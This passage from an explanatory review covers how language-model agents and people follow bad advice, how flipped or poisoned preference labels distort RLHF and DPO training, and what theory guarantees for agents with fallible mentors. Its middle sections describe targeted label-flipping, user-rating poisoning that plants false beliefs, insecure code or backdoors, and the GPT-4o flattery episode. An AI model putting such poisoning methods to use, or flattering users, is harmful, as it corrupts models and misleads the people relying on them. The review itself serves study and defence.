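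Zhao and colleagues then trained the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards for addressing the false claims and answering correctly. It learned to correct every false claim in 89% of conversations, but its accuracy rose only to 55%. In 46% of conversations, it also asked further questions when nothing was unclear. A version trained only to ask for missing information corrected every false claim in just 64% of conversations, but its accuracy was higher, at 63%. Pointing out a falsehood and reasoning well afterwards seem to be partly separate skills.

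### Errors that give no warning

An agent can pick up a wrong fact from what it reads, without anyone arguing for it. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) made one change at a time to the user's request, the written procedure, notes from earlier work or the description of a tool. Each change removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or inserted an error. Ten models attempted 25 professional tasks, in fields such as banking and law, and 25 tasks with everyday software. Their average score fell by 21.8% on the professional tasks, from 70.3 to 55.0, and by 26.4% on the software tasks, from 25.0 to 18.4.

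General ability predicted these losses poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on an index of overall capability, but on the professional tasks Pro lost 4% of its score and Flash lost 47%.

The researchers read the full record of 30 failures in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed the unaltered version of the task. In 27 of them, the model never wrote that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, its first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and use it in the rest of the work. It never wrote that its input might have been changed. These records come from the model whose performance fell most on the professional tasks. They also include only failures, so they would miss any cases in which the model questioned a value and recovered.

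Small errors can do more damage than conspicuous ones. When Xu and colleagues rewrote a tool's description to make it false, the success rate of another model, Hunyuan-3-High, dropped by 21 points. Adding a tool that didn't exist or removing a real one lowered it by only about five points. A missing tool produces an error message, but a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no sign that the description is wrong. Each comparison rests on about 20 cases, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

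Agents can also rely too heavily on what a user reports. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one language model to simulate difficult users for another. Their program, TIPER, rewrites the simulated user's habits based on an agent's failures to provoke more of them, and rejects any version that makes the task impossible. A typical difficult user gives very little information or makes requests one at a time. Agents did worse with these users in all 28 combinations of agent and task type, by a median of 22.9 points.

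In the failures that the researchers classified, GPT-5.4 often accepted a user's report without verifying it, particularly when the user said little or didn't correct the agent's mistaken assumptions. The users weren't lying, and the researchers found only an association between their habits and the agent's errors. A human check of 150 failures from the study found an identifiable mistake by the agent in 143, so impossible tasks explain few of them.

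The results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because TIPER searches for users who cause the most trouble. The size of the effect also depends on which model plays the user. In telephone support, the same written habits lowered GPT-5.4's score by 25.3 points when one model played the user and by fewer than five when either of two others did.

### Is training for agreeableness to blame?

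Earlier research has linked training on human approval to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the same training could also make a model trust other sources too readily. They call this explanation plausible but didn't test it. A direct test would give the same model identical advice before and after such training and compare its responses.

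The other evidence that models follow misleading advice because they tend to please users is mixed. The advisor was a third party, so this tendency would have to extend beyond the user. The instructions introduced its messages as suggestions from an external advisor, and a model might reasonably assume that a developer who passes on suggestions expects them to be useful. A one-sentence warning recovered almost half of the lost points, which suggests that such assumptions matter. In AskBench, the false claims came from the user, so a tendency to please should have done the most harm there, yet the two stronger models lost only about nine points.

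Sycophancy could still contribute. But people also follow bad advice without being trained the way language models are, so deference to an advisor doesn't require sycophancy.

### People who abandon correct answers

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people identify targets in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

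| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed with people in half of the rounds, so its worthless advice lowered overall accuracy in the laboratory from 72% to roughly 63%. Its appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot had no more influence than one on a screen. Online, people changed their answer in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid and 65% of those with a plain machine that answered in a text box.

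Whether participants deferred depended on their confidence and their opinion of the robot, so they weren't simply being obedient. Those who changed their answer had been less confident in it (49 on a scale from 0 to 100) than those who kept theirs (66). People who considered the robot intelligent changed their answers more often. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given that belief, it was sensible to defer when unsure. The belief was wrong, but they had almost no way to discover this, because nobody told them which answers were right.

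Participants could learn little about the robot's reliability from how often it disagreed with them. A robot that was right 72% of the time, independently of the participant, would still have disagreed in 40% of rounds, or about five out of 12, while the random robot disagreed in about six. The participants were students and members of the public in a task designed to leave them unsure, so the results don't show how trained soldiers would behave with real equipment.

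*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports an earlier experiment in which people chose among suspects and an AI named one whom almost nobody picked unaided. Of those who heard the AI's verdict, 35% chose that suspect, more than chose any other. When asked why, they said they trusted AI and believed it didn't make mistakes.

### Telling people how good the advisor is

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) examined whether people handle bad advice better if they know the advisor's record. The 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts. Half of the participants learned its score before they decided.

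| AI's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Change in accuracy, score hidden | Change in accuracy, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When the AI's score was hidden, people switched about equally often regardless of its quality. They expected it to be right on three out of five transcripts, so the best AI met their expectations and the others fell short. Knowing the score made people rely less on the two weaker AIs and prevented the loss from the worst one. The changes of two points or less could be due to chance.

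Participants could follow a bad advisor too often, but they also trusted the best AI too little. Anyone who copied all its guesses would have been right 60% of the time, while participants' final guesses were right 48% of the time without the score and 46% with it. This was probably because they overestimated themselves. On average, they gave their own guesses about a 60% chance of being right, but over the whole experiment only 35% were, barely better than picking one of three contestants at random.

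Each AI had its own five transcripts, and the worst AI's transcripts were also the hardest for people. This affects comparisons between the AIs, but not the effect of showing the score, because people read the same transcripts whether or not they saw the score.

Distrust can also depend on the kind of question. A person might accept a robot's opinion about what an image shows but reject its opinion about whether to fire. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, some participants received ethical advice from a robot. Many questioned whether a machine could understand morality, even when they agreed with its recommendation, and none reported following it blindly. These findings come from participants' written explanations, and people may not notice or admit how much advice has influenced them.

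### A beginner with three chess advisors

None of these participants could question their advisors or hear them argue with one another. An informal experiment called Deception Chess allowed both. In one game, a beginner played against a chess program with help from three much stronger players. One was honest and the other two were trying to make him lose. Following the majority would have meant following the dishonest advisors, so he had to judge the arguments.

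The beginner lost the game. At the decisive moment, one liar recommended capturing a rook. The honest advisor insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and the beginner took the rook at once. Afterwards he said he was sure that the advisor who recommended the capture had been lying, but he didn't say when he had become sure. He hadn't realised that there was a second liar, but once he knew, he named the right person with 90% confidence.

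We can't tell from one game how often liars would win. The beginner also struggled with chess notation and made at least one move that his advisors hadn't suggested, so deception wasn't the only cause of his defeat. But the game illustrates a difficulty that may grow with the gap in skill. The advisors could discuss specific lines only one or two moves ahead with him, so they mostly argued from general principles, and the honest advisor found it hard to show that his principles were the right ones. The liars seemed to have less of an advantage in an earlier game with a smaller gap in skill.

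### Too much trust and too little

The experiments can't establish whether people or language models resist bad advice better. People changed their answers in 58% to 67% of disagreements with a robot that responded at random, and the models behaved roughly as if they obeyed harmful advice on 57% of tasks. But the models' adviser, GPT-5, had the right answer and wrote arguments against it, whereas the robot only disagreed. The people were also unsure of what they had seen, while the models were given the relevant text.

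People and models both sometimes trusted bad advice too much and good advice too little. Most models accepted nearly all helpful advice until the researchers added a defence, but Claude Opus 4.8's score in online shopping fell slightly with a helpful advisor, from 70% to 60%. In the lie-detection study, people copied the worst AI too often and got less than half of the possible benefit from the best one.

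A general warning can make models less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to reject good advice. Telling the models to be careful, in the same words for both advisors, made them follow both less. The lie-detection study instead gave a separate accuracy score for each AI, which reduced reliance mainly on the weak ones. Such a score requires verified outcomes on similar questions.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced excessive trust. But participants in the drone simulation and readers of the game-show transcripts had already chosen an answer before they received advice, and many still switched to a worse one. Forming an independent opinion first isn't enough if the advice can then replace it. The vigilance harness avoids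 this problem by withholding the argument. A hospital could do the same by having a second clinician assess an AI's recommended treatment without reading the AI's reasons.

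## What happens when bad answers become training data?

Most preference feedback doesn't get the kind of check that a second clinician gives a recommended treatment, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. If an annotator marks the worse of two replies as better, training turns that mark into slight changes across billions of parameters, and these affect later conversations that resemble the original one. The developer can't locate those changes and delete them. Removing the comparison and retraining would work, but somebody would first have to find the bad comparison, and there is rarely a verified outcome to check it against.

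Datasets can also outlast models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still train on HH-RLHF, a public collection of about 160,000 comparisons from 2022, so new models can still learn its errors.

### Random flips shrink a preference, aimed flips reverse it

The earlier formula for how annotators choose between two replies is called the *Bradley–Terry model*, after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If g is the gap in hidden quality between replies A and B, the chance that an annotator prefers A is p = σ(g). A gap of 2 gives 88%. Training a reward model reverses the calculation by estimating the gap from annotators' choices. If annotators prefer A in 88% of the comparisons, the estimated gap is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2.

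Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, add a second stage in which some labels flip after the annotator has judged. If each label flips with probability ε, the dataset records a win for A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

At ε = 20%, the 88% becomes 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 73%, and the estimated gap falls from 2 to 1.

| True gap | Estimate with 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 50% flips |
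|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 0 |

The better reply still wins most of its recorded comparisons as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, but large gaps shrink the most. With 10% flips, even a perfect reply wins only 90% of its recorded comparisons against a terrible one, so no estimated gap can exceed 2.2. A flaw that is really four times as serious as another looks only 2.6 times as serious, and a chatbot trained on these estimates may accept too many serious flaws to avoid minor ones. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flips can lower a model's win rate against a comparison model by 30%.

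Flipped labels do much more harm when they are aimed at one subject than when they are random. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 comparisons, of which 300 concern whether a chatbot should tell people with chest pain to get help at once. Honest annotators prefer the urgent reply in 264 of the 300, an estimated gap of 2. If 150 labels flip at random across the whole dataset, about two of them fall among the 300, and the gap hardly changes. If an attacker instead flips 150 of the comparisons that the urgent reply won, that reply is left with 114 wins and 186 losses. The estimated gap falls to −0.5, and training pushes the chatbot to play down chest pain. The attacker has changed 0.75% of the dataset, and 115 flips would have been enough to reverse the preference.

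### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a popular training method that needs no separate reward model. It reads an implied score for each reply from the chatbot's own probabilities:

score = β × ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model).

The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. At β = 1, a score gap of 2 means that training has multiplied the odds of the better reply over the worse one by e², or about 7.4. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the score gap into p, the model's probability that the recorded winner is better. Ordinary DPO then minimises the average of −ln p over all comparisons. This loss treats every label as correct, so a flipped label that the model rates 98% likely to be wrong gets a large penalty of 3.9.

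Xu and colleagues correct the loss by putting the flips into the formula. The simplest case assumes that every label has the same known flip rate ε. The method first calculates p as before. It then works out how likely the flawed process was to record this label, which is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and minimises

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)].

If 20% of labels are flipped and the true preference for the better reply is 88%, the dataset records a win for that reply 73% of the time. The corrected loss is lowest when 0.2 + 0.6p equals 73%, which gives p = 88%. With enough data, the model learns the original 88% preference instead of the shrunken 73%.

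The correction changes how strongly each comparison pulls on the model. The table assumes a flip rate of 20% and includes two earlier corrections, cDPO (Mitchell, 2023) and rDPO (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). A negative number means the comparison pushes the model away from the recorded winner.

| Model's probability that the label is right | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
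| 2% | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.10 | 0.43 |

Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model, and many of those are flipped. The corrected loss gives these labels almost no weight, so it also learns little from a correct label when the model is confidently wrong. rDPO instead adds the same amount to every label's weight. Because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, the resulting update is, on average, the same as it would be with clean data.

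All this depends on the assumed flip rate. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the model learns a gap of 1.3 instead of 2. Assuming 25% gives a gap of 3.1. If the developer assumes 30%, no value of p fits the data, so the loss keeps pushing the model towards complete certainty. Overestimating the noise is therefore more dangerous here than underestimating it. Noise also slows learning even when the developer knows the rate exactly. For closely matched replies, 20% flips require about 2.8 times as many comparisons as no flips, and 40% flips require 25 times as many.

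A single error rate is unrealistic because annotators make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others. Xu and colleagues' full method estimates the probability that each comparison's label is reversed, using the length of the replies, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. If that probability exceeds one half, training on the comparison moves the model towards the reply labelled as worse.

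None of these features would necessarily identify an attacker who targets one subject. In the chest-pain example, a loss that assumed the correct overall rate of 0.75% would still leave the preference reversed. The method also can't correct a bias that most annotators share, because it can't distinguish a consistent bias from a preference.

### Comparisons that an adversary can flip

Theorists study adversarial flips in the *contextual dueling bandit*. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation, picks two options and is told which one the advisor prefers. A chatbot is in this position when it shows its user two drafts and asks which is better. An option's quality is a weighted sum of d known features, and the agent has to learn the weights. Its regret is the total, over all rounds, of how far both options fall short of the best one.

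Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let an adversary see the two options and the true answer before it decides whether to flip that answer. It can do so at most C times. Their algorithm's regret is of the order

d√T + dC,

ignoring logarithms and a factor for how informative the comparisons are. With 10 features and a million rounds, the first term is 10,000. A thousand flips make the second term 10,000 as well, so up to about that number the adversary doesn't change the order of the regret. If it flips 1% of the answers, the second term rises to 100,000. C then grows in step with T, and the bound no longer promises that the average loss per round shrinks as the agent gains experience.

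The algorithm gives less weight to answers about unfamiliar options. When the agent has seen few similar comparisons, one false answer can move its estimates a long way, so the algorithm caps how much any answer can move them. The cap is inversely proportional to C, so all the false answers together can shift the estimates by no more than ordinary chance would. Honest answers about unfamiliar options also count for less, so the agent learns about those options more slowly.

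No algorithm can avoid the dC term. Di and colleagues prove this with an example in which one of d options is best and the rest are equally good. The best option should win 75% of its comparisons, but the adversary replaces the answers with coin tosses until that option has appeared C times. Until then, every comparison looks like a toss-up. With 20 options and C = 50, 250 rounds of comparing two options give 500 appearances, enough for at most ten options to reach 50 each. If the best option is among the others, the agent has learned nothing about which one it is. It has to test each option about C times, and it loses reward while doing so.

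The developer must also choose in advance how many flips to tolerate, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true number is higher. Tolerating about √T flips barely increases regret, but that is only 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. Earlier work by He and colleagues (2022) showed that an agent with the best possible regret on clean data can't be sure of learning when the adversary flips many more than that. The robust active learner described earlier didn't need a limit set in advance, but its adversary had to decide when to lie before seeing the cases.

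Flips do more damage still if the agent cares most about rare disasters. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that judges a policy by its average result in the worst share α of cases. Over K attempts, their bound is of the order

d√(K/α) + dC/α,

again ignoring the factor for how informative the comparisons are. For a hospital that looks at the worst 5% of outcomes, the first term is about 4.5 times as large as for one that looks at the average, and the second is 20 times as large. The measure gives a bad case up to 1/α times its normal weight, so an adversary gains most by distorting the agent's view of those cases.

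Both bounds count flips regardless of who made them. They therefore cover a crowd of imperfect annotators as long as the total number of flips stays below C, but they don't account for some annotators being better than others. Methods that estimate each advisor's accuracy could add that information, though they have the weaknesses described earlier.

### What one user's ratings can change

In the first poisoning studies of preference training, attackers typically controlled both the questions and the replies in the poisoned data, or could alter labels that other people had supplied. In 2023 Rando and Tramèr used poisoned feedback to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that disables a model's safeguards. Another early attack, RLHFPoison, flipped labels to make a chatbot write longer replies.

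*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested a much weaker attacker, an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate the model's replies but can't write the replies. Developers who train on such ratings have generally considered this safe, partly because they expect many users' ratings to outweigh one person's. The researchers tried to teach a 7-billion-parameter language model three kinds of falsehood or bad habit. In the standard test, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 ratings. For comparison, a privileged attacker could put false statements directly into the training data.

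| | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented creatures, privileged attacker | 5% | 97% | 93% |
| Invented creatures, ordinary user | 5% | 51–65% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news, ordinary user | 34% | 81% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code, ordinary user | – | 53% | 60% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the attacker's answer. The privileged attacker's results are an upper bound and establish that preference training can change what a model states as fact, not just its tone. The ordinary user had less effect. Each multiple-choice question had two options, so guessing would give the false answer half the time. At 51%, the model had lost its preference for the true answer but had not clearly gained one for the false answer. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented creatures or the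 financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

Insecure code was the exception, and probably the most worrying result. The attack worked on open programming tasks with 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and only had to produce it more often, whereas an invented creature contradicted what it had learned. Coding assistants are trained on plenty of bad code, so an attacker has many such patterns to choose from.

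The attack was also hard to detect. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed it.

The training method seems to matter more than the paper's summary suggests. The results in the table come from KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, the researchers report effects of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open questions. They describe the two methods as comparably vulnerable, but the DPO effects are several times smaller. They also tested small open models, and commercial systems may filter their users' ratings.

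### How few flips are enough?

An attacker who can alter existing labels can choose which ones to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, work out how many flips it takes to steer DPO towards a model of the attacker's choice. They study *log-linear* models, in which a reply's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, flipping a given label changes the *gradient*, the direction and size of each training step, by the same amount throughout training. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose effects add up to the required shift.

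This gives a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs. If the required shift has size 20 and each flip contributes at most 2, the attacker needs at least ten flips, and ten are enough only if they all push in the same direction. If their directions are unrelated, the attacker needs at least 100. If no two flips are more than slightly aligned (a similarity of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), the minimum is 28. A varied dataset is therefore harder to poison than one full of near-duplicates.

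In one experiment on 50 real comparisons, the researchers first picked seven to flip and defined the target as the result of those flips. Seven flips were then enough to bring the trained model very close to the target. This confirms that software can find such a set of flips, but not that seven flips would achieve anything an attacker wants.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) starts from the earlier attack that flips 5% of the labels to make replies longer. Its method looks for a smaller set of flips that would produce the same reward model. Such a set often exists when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, because many different sets of labels then lead to the same result.

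On HH-RLHF, the method reduced the number of flips needed by 20% to 30%. For one model, the number fell from about 8,000 to 5,600, but the attack also became weaker, lengthening replies by 27% instead of 55%. The reduction was 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and there was none on a dataset with under 4,000, which had fewer comparisons than features. Even the improved attack needed thousands of flips to change something as general as the length of replies.

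### Does honest feedback dilute an attack?

The evidence seems to conflict on whether ordinary ratings dilute the effect of poisoned ones. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned ratings. They conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, and cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues that found the same for other kinds of poisoned training data. But according to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

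The two results concern attackers with different goals. An attacker who wants to replace the whole policy has to overcome every honest comparison. In Yang and colleagues' theory, the required shift is a sum over the entire dataset, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles the number of flips needed. Changing one narrow belief requires overcoming only the honest feedback relevant to it. The 10,000 ordinary ratings in the experiment were general, and Hillel and colleagues suspect that most were irrelevant to the false news.

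In the chest-pain example, 150 aimed flips left the urgent reply with 114 wins out of 300. About 95 new honest comparisons on chest pain would give it a majority again. If 1.5% of new comparisons concern chest pain, as in the original dataset, the developer would need about 6,300 new comparisons across all subjects. Raising the estimated gap to 1.6, compared with the original 2, would need about 200,000. If nobody else asks about the attacked subject, such as an invented animal, no honest comparisons would arrive to dilute the attack.

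Adding more users doesn't help if the number of attackers grows with them. Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would stop one person from supplying 200 ratings, unless that person can open many accounts. A developer could also look for subjects where a few accounts supply most of the ratings, since an attacker has the most influence there.

The experiment is good evidence that general feedback fails to cancel a narrow attack, but weak evidence that 100 ratings could make a commercial chatbot spread false news. It used multiple-choice questions about a subject on which the model was already wrong a third of the time, and the same kind of attack had no lasting effect on open questions.

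### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai, who had studied the flipping attack, published a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It scores each comparison by how much flipping its label would change training, and doesn't try to find the flipped labels. The score depends on how different the two replies are, not on which one won, so an attacker can't alter it by flipping the label. If the developer expects at most K flips, Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight.

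Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any K flips can move the gradient from its value on the full, clean dataset. One part of the limit accounts for flips among the comparisons left after trimming, and the other for the clean data that trimming removes. Under further conditions, the result also limits how much the finished model can differ from one trained on clean data.

A numerical example makes the guarantee look less impressive. Take 10,000 comparisons and up to 500 flips, where the 500 highest scores average 1.5 and the next highest is 1. Without any defence, the worst attack shifts the gradient by at most 500 × 1.5 / 10,000, or 0.075. Trimming lowers this to 500 × 1 / 9,500, or about 0.053. But deleting the 500 comparisons can itself shift the gradient, and under the paper's general formula this second shift can be as large as 0.125. The combined limit is about 0.178, which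 is looser than the 0.075 for ordinary DPO with no defence. Trimming helps if the deleted comparisons would have taught the model much the same as the rest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Yang and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't rank the methods.

The experiments used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit users' votes, with 30% of the labels flipped, which the researchers call a severe stress test. They measured how far each model was from one trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the ideal case for Trim-K, because it deleted exactly the labels that the attacker had flipped.

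An attacker who aimed at a particular target was much harder to stop. The researchers added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which brought DPO to 0.130. Adding Trim-K improved this only to 0.118, and Soft-Trim-K to 0.123. With smaller attacks, the defences could do more harm than the flipped labels, because they discarded good data or reduced its influence. An attack like the one on chest pain, which changes less than 1% of the labels, may well be small enough for this to happen.

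The guarantee covers only log-linear models, and the researchers have run only preliminary tests on small models of other kinds. It also fails if the attacker makes more than K flips. A developer can set K high to be safe, but doing so loses more honest data.

### Flattery without an attacker

User ratings can make a model worse even if every user is honest. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure when listing the known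 risks of learning from user feedback.

The ratings were probably accurate reports of what people liked at the time, so methods for detecting flipped labels would have found little to remove. The mistake was to treat the ratings as a measure of how good the replies were.

Adding more ratings, even honest ones, makes this problem worse. If 55% of users prefer a flattering reply to an accurate one, the Bradley–Terry model scores the flattering reply about 0.2 higher. Going from a thousand ratings to a million removes almost all the doubt about that figure. A loss that corrects for 10% random flips would raise the estimated gap to about 0.25, because it would treat some of the votes for accuracy as noise. To detect the problem, a developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on what users like, such as how often the model corrects a user who is wrong.

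## What can be guaranteed when mistakes are irreversible and the mentor is fallible?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days and restored the earlier model, but no one can undo a surgical robot's fatal cut. An agent that can make permanent mistakes can't safely learn by trial and error, so it depends heavily on whoever it asks. Several theorems establish how well such an agent can do with a fallible mentor. Related research examines when an agent that doubts a person's judgement should act against it.

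### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a numerical version. In one environment, the agent earns 1 point per round as long as it takes action *a*, but once it takes action *b*, it earns nothing from then on. In a second environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that starts with *a* can earn every point in the first environment but earns none in the second. Choosing by a single coin toss loses half the points on average in both. Over a million rounds, every possible rule therefore has an expected loss of at least about 500,000 points in one of the two environments.

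Kosoy calls a state with such permanent losses a *trap*. Most learning algorithms with guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that somebody resets the environment after each attempt, or by measuring regret only from the situation the agent has already reached. By that last measure, an agent in Hell has zero regret, because no available action would do better. Algorithms that keep exploring at random will eventually enter every trap they encounter.

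A mentor can supply the missing information, because the agent can see which action she takes without having to try the other one.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Access to a mentor doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even if the mentor would always avoid one. If her policy can be arbitrarily complicated, her answers about past cases may not be enough to predict her answer in the next one.

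The agent can do better under two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The other, *local generalisation*, is that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance D apart, using her action from one in the other adds at most L × D to the chance of catastrophe, where L is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot.

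Plaut and colleagues (2025) use these assumptions to build an agent that can also earn high reward. At each step, the agent predicts what the mentor would do. It then searches its stored cases for the most similar one in which she took that action. If the case is close enough, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks her, copies her action and stores the new case. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

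A wrong prediction does little harm, because the agent only takes actions that the mentor took in nearly the same situation. The agent's extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, is at most the number of wrong predictions times the harm each can do. With T steps and situations described by n features, both regret and the number of questions grow in proportion to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

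ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps with one feature, the agent asks about 32,000 questions, or 3% of the time. It makes about 32 wrong predictions that each add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of about three points. Over 100 million steps, the share of questions and the extra risk both fall to about 1%.

The figures are much worse for realistic problems. With ten features, the same formula implies that the agent would ask on 53% of a million steps, and it would take 10^33 steps to bring that down to 3%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that with many features, the number of questions grows almost as fast as T. Their agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which means always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

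The guarantee measures the agent against the mentor, so it does not protect against her mistakes. The agent never observes rewards, so it cannot discover that she is wrong. If her policy has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster for the year, the agent's chance approaches 90%.

### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that observes rewards and has its own beliefs about how the world works. The agent takes its possible world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst result across these models is best.

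Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor decide if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if every plan it has could end with no reward.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event of a kind that has never happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action. The proof uses a world-model that exactly matches the real world until the event occurs, after which all reward stops forever. No observation before the event can count against this model, so it stays among those the agent considers if β is high enough. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan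 or hands over to the mentor.

The designers don't have to define the catastrophe or even think of it, which is the main attraction of the result. But the required pessimism may be extreme. The chance that the agent breaks a precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and c is how probable the doomsday version is relative to the true one. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a β of 95% gives a limit of 50, which is useless for a probability. Reducing the limit to 1% takes a β of 99.999%. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help, because the agent could learn enough to give the true model a much higher probability before it acts alone.

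The agent also treats unprecedented good events the same way as unprecedented bad ones, so it would leave the first use of a new treatment to the mentor. In familiar situations, though, it can do better than she does. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

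In general, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it asks her falls to zero. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. If the mentor has already led the agent into a trap, the theorem guarantees only that it will eventually do at least as well as she would from there. The calculations are far too large to carry out except with very simple sets of world-models.

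### A mentor who is usually wrong but never fatally

Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy even if its mentor rarely chooses the best action. For this to hold, the mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every situation must have more than some minimum chance, such as 1%, of taking an action that is best in the long run.

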